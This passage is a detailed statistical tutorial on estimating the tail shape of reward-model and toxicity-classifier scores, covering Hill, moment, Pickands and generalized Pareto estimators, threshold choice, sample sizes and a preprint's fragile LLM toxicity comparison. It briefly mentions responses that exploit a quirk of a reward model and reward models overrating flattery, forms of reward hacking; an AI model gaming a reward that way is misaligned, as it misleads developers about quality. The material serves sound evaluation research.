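| Exponential | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The values in the first three rows fall towards zero, but very slowly. On the top 1%, the lognormal gives almost the same value as the Pareto distribution. On the top 10%, even the normal distribution gives 0.29, which would be a reasonable value for a power law.

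How the estimate changes as the threshold rises is more informative than its size. For a power law it settles at a positive value, and for the other distributions it keeps falling. Kwa and colleagues apply this rule by treating a Hill plot that fails to stabilize as no evidence of a heavy tail. They are right to claim only that, because such a plot is not evidence of a light tail either. The estimate for a lognormal never stabilizes at a positive value, yet the lognormal's tail is heavy enough for their theorem about unlimited proxy reward to apply. The estimates for the Student-t samples in *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes* also failed to stabilize, even though the tails of those distributions are power laws.

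### Why adding a constant changes the estimate

The Hill estimate, H, depends on where zero is on the score scale because it uses ratios of scores. When the exceedances are small compared with the threshold, H is roughly the average exceedance divided by the threshold. Adding a positive constant to every score raises the threshold but doesn't change the exceedances, so H falls.

For the top 1% of a standard normal distribution, the threshold is 2.33 and H is about 0.13. If we add 10 to every score, H drops to about 0.03, and if we subtract 2, it rises to about 0.62, though neither shift changes the tail's shape. Since preference training leaves the zero point of a reward model arbitrary, a Hill estimate from raw scores partly measures that arbitrary choice.

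The shift can also hide a real power law. Adding 10 to every score from a Pareto distribution with α = 3 lowers the Hill estimate for the top 1% from 0.33 to 0.13, the same value as for the unshifted normal distribution. In theory the effect of a constant disappears as the threshold rises, because the scores above the threshold eventually become much larger than the constant. Here, though, the estimate recovers to 0.31 only for the top millionth of scores.

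Negative scores are also a problem because they have no real logarithms. According to RDocumentation, a Hill plot function in R ignores non-positive data. If a reward model gives most responses negative scores, such software drops them, and a threshold described as the top 10% may be the top 10% of only the positive scores. An analyst should calculate k from the full sample size and check that the top k + 1 scores are all positive.

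Subtracting the sample median from every score before taking logarithms makes the estimate independent of the original zero. Adding 10 points to every score, for example, doesn't change it. But the median is no more natural as a zero point than the mean or the lower quartile, and each gives a different estimate. Hsu and colleagues avoid this choice by applying the Hill formula to the reciprocal of the gap between each score and an assumed maximum, but their result depends on that maximum.

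### Estimators that allow zero and negative shapes

Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan published the moment estimator in 1989 to extend Hill's method to every value of ξ. It uses the average log-excess H and also the average *squared* log-excess, M₂. The estimate is

ξ̂ = H + 1 − ½ / (1 − H²/M₂).

For a power law the log-excesses are exponential, and the mean square of an exponential variable is twice the square of its mean. H²/M₂ is therefore close to ½, the last two terms nearly cancel, and the estimate is close to H. If the log-excesses have a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, M₂ is smaller relative to H². The last two terms then have a negative sum, which can make the estimate negative.

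In the worked example, M₂ is 0.0173 and H²/M₂ is 0.641, so the estimate is 0.105 + 1 − 0.5/0.359 = −0.29. For ξ ≥ 0, its standard error is approximately √((1 + ξ²)/k), or about 0.32 for ten log-excesses when ξ = 0. These ten scores are compatible with both a normal tail and a power law with ξ = 0.3. The Hill estimate's standard error was about a tenth as large, but only because the Hill estimator assumes a power law.

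The next table compares the large-sample values of the two estimators on the top 1% of scores.

| Scores | Hill | Moment | True ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Standard normal plus 10 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Standard normal minus 2 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pareto, α = 3, plus 10 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Lognormal | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0 |

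The moment estimator also changes when we add a constant, but much less. It separates the unshifted normal distribution from the shifted Pareto, while the Hill estimator gives both the same value. The slightly negative values for the normal are expected. Belzile and Davison explain that normal exceedances approach their limiting shape of zero so slowly that, for practical purposes, the shape is negative. The lognormal is still a problem because its value of 0.25 would also fit a true power law.

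The moment estimator is more flexible than the Hill estimator but has higher variance. At ξ = 0.25, it needs about 17 times as many exceedances for the same standard error. It assumes that exceedances over a high threshold approach some generalized Pareto distribution, which is a much weaker condition than a power law. It also needs independent draws, a k that is small compared with the sample size, and positive top scores, because it still takes logarithms of ratios.

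Estimators built from differences between scores avoid the zero point altogether. James Pickands proposed the simplest in 1975:

ξ̂ = log[(Y₍ₖ₎ − Y₍₂ₖ₎) / (Y₍₂ₖ₎ − Y₍₄ₖ₎)] / log 2.

Shifting or rescaling all the scores doesn't change the estimate, because the shift cancels in each difference and the scale cancels in the ratio. For an exponential tail the two gaps are about equal, so the estimate is close to zero. It is positive if the gap nearer the top is wider and negative if that gap is narrower. With k = 2, the scores in the worked example give gaps of 0.7 and 0.8 and an estimate of −0.19. The assumptions are the same as for the moment estimator, except that the scores may be negative. But the Pickands estimator uses only three of the top 4k scores, and near ξ = 0 its standard error is about 1.8/√k, which is 1.3 here. An analyst would need around 1,300 scores in the tail to reduce the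 standard error to 0.1.

Belzile and Davison also discuss a newer estimator by Oorschot, Segers and Zhou (2023), which averages over many small subsets of the data and doesn't depend on location or scale. In the Padova data it varied smoothly with the threshold, while the other estimators were sensitive to the choice of threshold. It allows any real ξ, but Belzile and Davison say that its confidence intervals need more work. It takes logarithms of the gaps between scores, so it is undefined when scores are tied, which is a serious restriction for reward models because rounding often ties their highest scores. Ties can also make the Pickands estimator fail, by making one of its gaps zero.

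## Fitting the scores above a threshold

The Hill estimator assumes a power law, and its result changes when a constant is added to every score. The peaks-over-threshold method instead fits a distribution to the exceedances, the amounts by which scores pass a high threshold u. The distribution's shape ξ can be positive, zero or negative. Adding a constant to every score moves the threshold by the same amount, so the exceedances and the fit don't change.

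### The generalized Pareto distribution

Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, identified the distribution to fit. Under broad conditions there is a scale σ, which depends on u, such that as u rises towards the highest possible score,

P((Y − u)/σ > x | Y > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ) for every x > 0.

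When ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes e^(−x), and when ξ is negative it is zero for all x beyond −1/ξ. The limit means that exceedances over a high enough threshold nearly follow a two-parameter family, the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), even if ordinary scores are distributed quite differently. In practice the analyst treats the limit as exact above the chosen threshold, so an exceedance is larger than x with probability (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

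The scale σ has the same units as the scores and sets the size of a typical exceedance. The mean exceedance is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise. The shape ξ determines how the tail continues. With ξ = 0, 1 exceedance in 148 is larger than 5σ and 1 in 22,000 is larger than 10σ. With ξ = 0.2, these become 1 in 32 and 1 in 243. With ξ = −0.2 no exceedance can be larger than 5σ, because a negative shape implies a maximum score at u − σ/ξ. (A shape of zero doesn't imply a light tail, since the lognormal also has ξ = 0.)

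The earlier report *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* (de Haan, 1971) helps explain why the family is so small. If a light bulb has already burned for t hours and its lifetime is exponential, the distribution of its remaining life doesn't depend on t. For other lifetimes it does, but after rescaling it may approach a fixed form as t grows. If the bulb burns a little longer, the remaining life must then have the same form again, up to rescaling. If S(x) is the limiting probability of surviving another x rescaled hours, this requires S(x + y + cxy) = S(x)·S(y) for some constant c. For lifetimes with no upper limit, the only solutions are the exponential distribution (c = 0) and Pareto distributions (c > 0), and c is the shape ξ.

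The same property links the fits at different thresholds. If the exceedances over u follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ, the exceedances over a higher threshold v follow a GPD with the same shape ξ but with scale σ + ξ(v − u).

Pickands' condition holds for all common continuous distributions, but rounded scores can violate it. De Haan proves that exceedances approach the exponential limit only if the probability that a score equals a given value becomes negligible, as that value increases, compared with the probability that the score exceeds it. Exponential scores rounded to a fixed grid never meet this requirement, but the rounding does little harm when the grid spacing is small compared with σ.

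### Estimating the shape and scale

The density of an exceedance x is (1/σ)(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ − 1). Maximum likelihood multiplies these densities over the k exceedances and picks the ξ and σ that make the product largest. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Extreme Value Index*, show that when ξ isn't zero the solution satisfies two equations:

average of log(1 + ξx/σ) = ξ,

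average of 1/(1 + ξx/σ) = 1/(1 + ξ).

If we fix σ = ξu, then 1 + ξx/σ is the ratio of the score to the threshold, and the equation with the logarithm becomes the Hill estimator. The GPD fit estimates σ separately, so the estimated shape doesn't depend on where zero lies on the score scale. The equations are solved numerically, and the search can fail. For shapes below −1 the likelihood has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the fitted endpoint approaches the largest score, and for shapes at or below −1/2 the estimator behaves irregularly. Drees and his coauthors therefore search only shapes above −1/2.

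For ξ above −1/2, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with standard error (1 + ξ)/√k. Near ξ = 0, the standard error is 0.10 for 100 exceedances, 0.045 for 500 and 0.025 for 1,600. Like the Hill estimator's standard error, this formula assumes that the scores are independent.

The eleven scores in the Hill example give too few exceedances for a reliable fit. With the lowest score, 8.9, as the threshold, the ten exceedances run from 0.1 to 2.8, and maximum likelihood gives ξ = −0.42 and σ = 1.48. The fitted distribution has a ceiling at about 12.4, although the scores are typical of a normal distribution, which has none. The standard error formula gives 0.58/√10 = 0.18 and a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.06, which wrongly excludes zero. A profile-likelihood interval, which keeps every ξ whose best fit is not much less likely than the overall best, extends up to about 0.67.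 Belzile and Davison warn that the normal approximation may be poor in small samples, and they suggest using at least about 20 exceedances for any fit.

An analyst can also use the fit to extrapolate. If a fraction q of all scores lies above u, the score that a smaller fraction p exceeds is

u + (σ/ξ)·[(q/p)^ξ − 1].

In the example, q is 0.01. Under the best fit, 1 response in 100,000 scores above 12.2. Fixing ξ at 0.3, which is inside the profile interval, and refitting σ raises this estimate to about 29. The true value for the normal distribution used in the example is 14.8.

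### Choosing the threshold

Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as choosing k for the Hill estimator. A low threshold adds bias and a high one adds noise. The bias depends on how fast the tail approaches its limiting form, which can be very slow for common distributions.

Belzile and Davison calculate the local shape by first dividing the tail probability at a score by the density there. This ratio acts as the scale σ of the exceedances, and its rate of change with the score acts as the shape. The table gives this local shape at four thresholds. A fit averages over the scores above its threshold, so its estimate tends to match the local shape at a score somewhat above the threshold.

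| Distribution | Top 5% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the top 1%, the lognormal has a larger local shape than a Student t with 4 degrees of freedom, although its limit is smaller. The Student t with 10 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail, but it looks exponential at the top 1%. A larger sample narrows the interval around these local values, which can make the interval less likely to contain the limit.

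Analysts use two plots to look for a threshold above which the GPD fits. A mean excess plot shows the average amount by which scores above each threshold exceed it, plotted against the threshold. If the GPD fits, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so it is flat for an exponential tail and rises for a power law. A parameter stability plot shows the fitted ξ with its interval at each threshold, and the estimates should level off. As on a Hill plot, neighbouring estimates can agree by chance. Belzile and Davison caution that a stable plot doesn't guarantee a good fit.

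To check the fit, the analyst can plot the sorted exceedances against the values that the fitted GPD predicts, and add a band by simulating samples from the fitted distribution and refitting each one. The Anderson–Darling test measures the distance between the observed and fitted distributions as a single number, with extra weight at the two ends, and rejects the GPD if the distance is larger than chance would explain. Yano and colleagues applied this test to reward model scores, but for only one language model (Pythia 12B) and one set of mathematics problems (MATH). They also fitted distributions to all the scores instead of just the exceedances, and ordinary scores mostly determine such a fit.

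Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016) automate the choice of threshold in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*. They test the GPD at a series of thresholds and choose the lowest one above which it fits adequately, with a stopping rule to limit false rejections. Belzile and Davison object that the rule's guarantee requires independent tests, whereas these tests reuse the same scores, but they report that the resulting error seems small in simulations. Rounding is a more serious problem for reward model scores, because the test's standard critical values are valid only for unrounded data. A likelihood fit can allow for rounding by treating each score as an interval. On a grid of 0.0625, for example, a score of 13.6875 becomes the interval from 13.65625 to 13.71875.

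The Padova rainfall data show how much the choice of threshold can matter. Fourteen methods that use a GPD gave thresholds with between 34 and 663 exceedances, and their estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Their estimates of the daily rainfall expected once in 100 years varied much less, from 108 to 125 mm, while methods based mostly on the Hill estimator gave 48 to 348 mm. The agreement among the GPD fits is only partly reassuring, because estimating a 100-year level from a record of 139 summers requires hardly any extrapolation.

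Belzile and Davison found no method that was best for every distribution, and concluded that in most cases "there is no 'correct threshold' to be chosen", since tails change gradually. For a reward model, it makes sense to publish a plot of ξ against the threshold, with the number of exceedances at each point, instead of an estimate from a single threshold.

### How many scores a comparison needs

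Suppose a developer wants to know whether one reward model has a heavier tail than another. With k exceedances from each, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is (1 + ξ)√(2/k). A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of observing one that large, the true difference Δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for k gives

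k ≥ 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(1 + ξ)²/Δ² ≈ 15.7·(1 + ξ)²/Δ².

The table applies this formula to shapes near zero.

| True difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Scores per model, 95% threshold | Scores per model, 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 628,000 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 | 320,400 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 157,000 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 39,300 |

Detecting a difference in shape half as large takes four times as many exceedances. Heavier tails also require more, and for shapes near 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 2,650 exceedances per model. Comparing one model with a fixed value, such as ξ = 0, takes about half as many exceedances per model as comparing two models.

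The formula accounts for sampling noise but not bias. At a 95% threshold, several hundred exceedances would be enough to distinguish normal scores from exponential ones, even though both have a limiting shape ξ of zero. The tails would really differ at that threshold, but a developer could easily mistake this for a difference in ξ.

### A protocol for comparing tails

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, a 2026 preprint, Luca Zhou tested whether ξ provides information about language models that simpler statistics don't. Four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection for provoking toxic text. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, gave each completion a probability of being toxic. Estimating a tail from a neural network's scores is the same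 statistical problem whether the network is a toxicity classifier or a reward model.

The sampling settings are better suited to this comparison than to a test of the theorem on heavy-tailed rewards. The models generated one completion per prompt, so the scores are independent but can be used to estimate only the tail pooled across prompts. They also used top-p sampling at 0.9, which suppresses some of the rarest responses.

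Zhou wanted to find two models with similar average toxicity and similarly bad worst cases but different tail shapes. Zhou set five criteria for a pair of models before the full runs, to avoid choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.10 |
| Equal tail averages | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst 10% of scores lies within ±0.20 |
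| Sample size | Each model has at least 500 exceedances |
| Goodness of fit | The Anderson–Darling test gives p > 0.05 for both models |
| Stability | Moving the threshold 2 percentile points up or down changes each ξ by less than 0.05 |

The tolerances for the two averages are in logits, the log-odds log(s/(1 − s)) of a probability s. The gates on these averages require positive evidence that the averages are close, since a small sample can fail to show a difference between very different models. A pair that passed all five gates counted as different in shape if their 95% intervals for ξ didn't overlap and their estimates of ξ differed by more than 0.10.

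This final rule is stricter than the test behind the sample-size formula. For two intervals of equal width to separate, the estimates must be 2.77 standard errors of the difference apart, while the test requires only 1.96. In simulations with exact GPD samples, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials with 1,500 exceedances per model, but a true difference of 0.10 in at most about 46%. When the shapes were equal, it falsely detected a difference in at most 4% of trials. Each rate comes from only 80 trials and could be off by several percentage points. The simulations are the only evidence that the protocol can detect a real difference, because no pair of real models passed every gate.

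### The pilot with 2,000 prompts

In a pilot, Zhou added random noise to the vectors that represent Qwen's input tokens. With 2,000 prompts and a 95% threshold, ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with moderate noise. With all 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The Anderson–Darling test did not detect a problem in the pilot, with p-values between 0.61 and 0.86. With only 100 exceedances, it can reject only a very bad fit.

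The preprint presents the gap of 0.28 as a false positive that a careless analyst would have published, but the analyst would have had to ignore a standard error of about 0.26 and two 95% intervals that overlapped widely. Still, some published tail estimates come without intervals, and a gap of 0.28 looks large to readers who don't know how noisy it is.

### Why probabilities can look heavy-tailed

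These pilot estimates were all far above zero because they were calculated from probabilities. The full runs of the four models, also using probabilities, gave shape estimates between 0.91 and 1.21 at the 95% threshold, which would mean extremely heavy tails. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the GPD for three of the four models. Zhou then converted the probabilities to logits and refitted the GPD. At a 99% threshold, the shape estimates were between −0.18 and 0.00, and the test did not reject the GPD for any of the four models.

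The preprint attributes the high estimates to the ceiling at 1. It supports this with a proposition that if a scorer gives some fraction of texts exactly the maximum score, the fitted shape approaches −1 as the threshold nears that maximum. This matches one result, the fitted shape of −1.01 for Mistral-Nemo at the 99% threshold, where 14% of the exceedances had probabilities above 0.9. But a ceiling makes the shape negative, so the proposition can't explain shapes of 0.9 to 1.2. In *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), for example, a GPD fit to cosine similarities, which also can't exceed 1, gave ξ = −0.39.

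The conversion from logits to probabilities gives a better explanation. A classifier like Detoxify computes an unbounded logit ℓ and outputs the sigmoid s = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). When s is small, it is almost equal to e^ℓ, so adding t to the logit multiplies s by about e^t. Suppose the logits have an exponential tail with scale b, so that a logit above a high level exceeds it by more than t with probability e^(−t/b). A score above the corresponding threshold then exceeds y times that threshold with probability of about y^(−1/b), which is a power law whose shape b is the scale of the logits' tail.

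Near the ceiling the effect reverses, because the gap 1 − s is almost equal to e^(−ℓ) and the same calculation gives a shape of −b. At any threshold s in the tail, the local shape is b(1 − 2s). For b = 1, that is 0.98 at s = 0.01, zero at s = 0.5 and −0.90 at s = 0.95.

A logit tail with b near 1 would thus produce both the positive estimates and the estimate of −1.01. The thresholds are consistent with this explanation. In the pilot without noise, the worst 10% of Qwen's scores averaged 0.0206. Half of those scores lie above the 95% threshold, so that threshold can't have been higher than 0.041, where the sigmoid is still close to an exponential. Refitting the saved logits at the 95% threshold would test the explanation, which predicts a scale of roughly 1. The published comparison changes both the transform and the threshold, from 95% to 99%, so it doesn't show how much each contributes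 to the drop in ξ.

This also means that a goodness-of-fit test can miss the problem. Between the threshold and the region near the ceiling, the probabilities follow an approximate power law, which a GPD can describe well. Qwen's probabilities passed the test (p = 0.08) with a fitted shape of 0.91.

Reward models with a linear final layer avoid the problem because their raw scores are unbounded. The problem returns if a developer passes the scores through a sigmoid to get a quality rating between 0 and 1. Developers can avoid this by analyzing the scores from before the sigmoid. Those scores may be impossible to recover from the ratings. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996, which corresponds to a logit of 5.5, and higher logits may all round to 1.

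Hsu and colleagues compute Hill estimates from 1/(1 − r), where r is a score between 0 and 1. These estimates also depend on the scale of the logits. When r is close to 1, the logarithm of 1/(1 − r) nearly equals the logit, so each estimate is roughly the average amount by which logits above the threshold exceed it. If the logits have an exponential tail with scale b, the estimate is about b, even though the logits' shape parameter is zero.

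### One threshold out of five

After the change to logits, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at thresholds of 95%, 96%, 97%, 98% and 99%. At the 97% threshold, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and their intervals didn't overlap. This comparison passed every test except stability, and Zhou treats the result as a product of searching through thresholds. Reporting it as a finding would be misleading because it was the best of 30 comparisons.

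But the evidence that this difference is spurious is weak. At the 97% threshold, each model has about 900 exceedances, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.045, and the observed difference is roughly three times that. At 99%, the two models still differed by 0.095 in the same direction. That was just short of the 0.10 minimum, and the intervals overlapped, but the higher threshold leaves only 300 exceedances per model, below the protocol's minimum of 500. With so few, the final rule would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than 10% of the time.

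The stability gate is also hard to pass. According to Belzile and Davison, the variance of the change in ξ between two nested thresholds is the difference between the variances of the two estimates. The change from 900 exceedances at 97% to 300 at 99% therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.047, even if the GPD holds exactly. With a tolerance of 0.05 on both sides and for both models, a pair with exact GPD tails would fail about half the time. At the 99% threshold the gate can't work as defined, because no threshold lies 2 percentile points higher. An analyst using the protocol should set the tolerance from the expected noise, for instance at twice the standard deviation of the change.

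Zhou acknowledges choosing the 99% threshold for the main result after seeing the data. The preprint's conclusion is also cautious. Only one of the six pairs had averages similar enough to compare, and Zhou detected no difference above the minimum for that pair. This leaves open whether ξ could distinguish other language models or reward models.

### When no single tail fits

Zhou also rescored the completions by their average negative log-likelihood per token under a language model. This score has no upper bound, so the sigmoid can't distort it. The Anderson–Darling test still rejected the GPD for every model at thresholds of 95%, 97% and 99%. The fitted shape parameters at 95% ranged from −0.35 to 0.13.

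The reason is that the highest-scoring completions included different kinds of text, such as a fragment of JavaScript, a leftover end-of-text marker and a list of unnatural formatting instructions. Each kind has its own distribution of scores, and a single GPD describes their mixture poorly. The same could happen with a reward model that overrates both very long answers and answers full of flattery. Transforming the scores wouldn't help then, so the analyst would need to read the responses above the threshold, sort them by type and fit each type separately, which requires enough exceedances of each.

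## Testing whether a tail is lighter or heavier than exponential

Even an exact value of ξ may not tell a developer whether a tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues' theorems treat a tail as heavy if it is heavier than exponential, whereas ξ separates power laws from everything lighter. A positive ξ means the tail is heavy, and a negative ξ means it is light because the scores have a maximum. When ξ = 0, the tail can be light, as in the normal and exponential distributions, or heavy, as in the lognormal and in stretched exponentials, whose tail probability is e^(−x^q) with q between 0 and 1.

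The hazard rate distinguishes tails lighter than exponential from heavier ones. It is the density at a score divided by the probability of exceeding that score. For light bulbs, it would be the rate at which bulbs that have lasted this long are failing now. *Classifying the Tails of Loss Distributions* (Halliwell, 2013) sorts the tails of insurance losses into light, medium and heavy by the value the hazard rate approaches as losses grow. A normal distribution's hazard rate rises without limit, an exponential's is constant, and a lognormal's or a power law's eventually falls toward zero.

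For a heavy tail with a smoothly falling hazard rate, the reciprocal of that rate grows without limit, and its slope approaches the shape ξ. For a Pareto distribution with α = 3, the reciprocal is x/3, so ξ = 1/3. For a stretched exponential with q = 1/2, it is 2√x, which also grows without limit, but its slope shrinks to zero. An exponential has a constant reciprocal hazard, so its slope is zero too. Because ξ = 0 for both the stretched exponential and the exponential, estimating ξ more precisely cannot distinguish them.

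*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* treats the two classifications as one. It describes ξ = 0 as exponential decay and calls the four language models' toxicity tails light because the shapes estimated from logits were near or below zero. For Qwen, the 95% interval on the top 1% of scores ran from −0.13 to 0.11. That interval contains the local shape of any lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of up to about 0.6. The intervals for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo were entirely below zero, which is better evidence that those tails fall faster than an exponential, at least over the scores in the sample.

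### Four tails at one threshold

Suppose an analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 500 of 30,000 scores. The threshold is the score that 1 response in 60 exceeds, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.045. The table gives the local shape, which is the slope of the reciprocal hazard, at that threshold.

| Distribution | Tail | Local shape | Distance from zero, in standard errors |
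|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | −0.14 | −3.2 |
| Exponential | light | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal, log-scale deviation 1 | heavy | +0.26 | +5.8 |
| Lognormal, log-scale deviation 0.2 | heavy | −0.06 | −1.4 |

The fitted values would lie somewhat closer to zero. The analyst would probably see that the wider lognormal has a heavier tail than an exponential. The analyst could not distinguish the narrower lognormal from an exponential, and its estimate tends towards a lighter tail.

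At this threshold, a lognormal with log-scale deviation s has a local shape of 0.40s − 0.14, so every lognormal with s below about 0.36 appears lighter than exponential. With s = 0.2, the local shape is positive only above the score that 1 response in 500,000 exceeds. Collecting 500 exceedances of that score would require scoring 250 million responses, and even there the local shape never rises above about 0.01.

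This mistake may do little harm in practice. When both distributions are measured in standard deviations above the mean, the narrow lognormal's tail overtakes the exponential's only once probabilities fall to around 1 in 10^68. Few people would call the lognormal heavy-tailed under Kwa and colleagues' working definition, which depends on how the tail behaves over the values that occur, but the theorem on unlimited proxy reward would still apply to it.

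### The mean excess plot

The mean excess plot guides the choice of threshold and also helps show whether a tail is lighter or heavier than exponential, because the mean excess equals the average reciprocal hazard over the scores above the threshold. The curve falls for lighter tails and rises for all smoothly heavier ones, including the lognormal and the stretched exponential, whose curves keep rising even though ξ is zero.

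The next table gives the mean excess at four thresholds, in units of each distribution's standard deviation.

| Distribution | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stretched exponential, q = 1/2 | 1.48 | 2.51 | 3.54 | 4.57 |
| Lognormal, log-scale deviation 1 | 1.30 | 2.31 | 3.79 | 5.90 |
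| Lognormal, log-scale deviation 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The narrow lognormal is misleading here too. Its mean excess falls until roughly the score that 1 in 200,000 responses exceeds, and only then rises.

A light tail can also produce a rising mean excess plot. Suppose 98% of scores are exponential with mean 1, and the other 2%, perhaps from responses that exploit a quirk of the reward model, are exponential with mean 3. The mean excess is 1.04 at a threshold of zero, 2.05 at 6 and 2.78 at 9. It levels off at 3, so the tail is light, but only about 1 score in 900 exceeds 9. In a sample of 30,000, the plot would therefore rise over almost the whole range of scores, and the tail would look heavier than exponential.

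The right-hand end of the plot is also noisy because few exceedances remain there. For an exponential tail, the relative standard error of a mean excess computed from k exceedances is 1/√k, the same as for the Hill estimator.

### The Weibull-tail coefficient

Another approach replaces ξ with a parameter that changes value within the ξ = 0 class. Suppose the tail probability behaves like e^(−x^(1/θ)), up to a scale factor and slowly changing corrections. The Weibull-tail coefficient θ is 1/2 for a normal distribution and 1 for an exponential, and values above 1 mean a heavy tail. Townes (2024), in *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions*, works with a closely related scale. A variable is q-subweibull if its tail falls at least as fast as e^(−λx^q) for some positive λ, so q corresponds to 1/θ. (In that literature, "subexponential" describes a tail no heavier than an exponential. Kwa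 and colleagues use the same word for a class of heavy tails.)

Beirlant, Gardes, Girard and others have developed estimators of θ. A simple one adapts the Hill estimator. Under this model, the score that a fraction p of responses exceeds is roughly proportional to (log 1/p)^θ, so the logarithm of the score rises in a straight line with log log(1/p), and the slope is θ. With Y₍ᵢ₎ as the ith largest of n scores, the estimate is

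θ̂ = Σ log(Y₍ᵢ₎/Y₍ₖ₊₁₎) / Σ [log log(n/i) − log log(n/(k+1))],

where both sums run from i = 1 to k. Its standard error is about θ/√k.

For the eleven scores in the Hill example, with n = 1,000 and k = 10, the sums are 1.053 and 1.718, which give an estimate of 0.61 with a standard error of 0.19. These scores are typical of a normal distribution, whose tail is lighter than exponential, so the estimate is correctly below 1.

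But θ̂ uses ratios of scores, so, like the Hill estimator, it depends on the zero point. Subtracting 5 from every score raises the estimate to 1.28, which would suggest a heavy tail. At realistic sample sizes, shifting the scores by an arbitrary constant can therefore move the estimate across the boundary.

Subtracting the median before taking logarithms makes the estimate reproducible, but it can still be wrong. At the threshold in the 30,000-score example, the local value of θ for a normal distribution centred at zero is 0.77, above its limit of 1/2. A lognormal has no finite θ because its local value grows without limit. At the same threshold, the local value for a lognormal with log-scale deviation 1 and no centring is 1.65. For the narrow lognormal it is 0.33 without centring and 0.95 after subtracting the median, so both estimates wrongly indicate a tail lighter than exponential.

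The coefficient also explains why estimates of ξ drift. For an exact tail of this form, the local shape at the score that a fraction p of scores exceed is (θ − 1)/log(1/p). With θ = 2, the local shape is 0.24 at p = 1/60 and 0.12 at p = 1/3,600. A shape that keeps shrinking this way but stays positive suggests a stretched exponential rather than a power law.

### Testing an exponential tail against a power law

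The likelihood-ratio test compares an exponential fit to the exceedances, which is the null hypothesis, with a generalized Pareto fit whose shape can vary. The statistic is twice the difference between the maximized log-likelihoods. In large samples, it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases if the tail is exponential. For the ten exceedances in the worked example, the log-likelihoods are −10.20 and −9.73, so the statistic is 0.94 and the test doesn't reject an exponential tail. The data resemble a normal distribution, whose tail is lighter than exponential, but ten exceedances are too few to detect the difference.

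*Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (Del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart, 2011) uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the exceedances divided by their mean. For an exponential distribution this ratio equals 1 at every threshold, and no other distribution has that property. For a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ below 1/2, the ratio is 1/√(1 − 2ξ) at every threshold, so ξ = 0.1 gives 1.12. If the tail is exponential, the ratio from k exceedances has a standard error of about 1/√k. The ratio doesn't depend on the zero point or scale of the scores.

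An analyst who plots this ratio against the threshold and looks for departures from 1 is in effect running hundreds of tests. Del Castillo and colleagues combine a few thresholds into one statistic instead. They start with n exceedances, then take the top half, the top quarter and so on, each time measuring exceedances from the new threshold. If c_j is the ratio for the top n/2^j values, the statistic is

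T_m = n · Σ 2^(−j) · (c_j − 1)², summed over j = 0 to m.

The null hypothesis is that the tail is exponential above the lowest threshold, and the alternative of interest is a power law. Large values of T_m are evidence against the null. With n = 500 and four thresholds (m = 3), T_m exceeded 10.72 in 5% of simulated exponential samples. Because the formula squares each deviation, a tail lighter than exponential also produces a large value, so the analyst has to check whether the ratios lie above or below 1 to tell the two cases apart.

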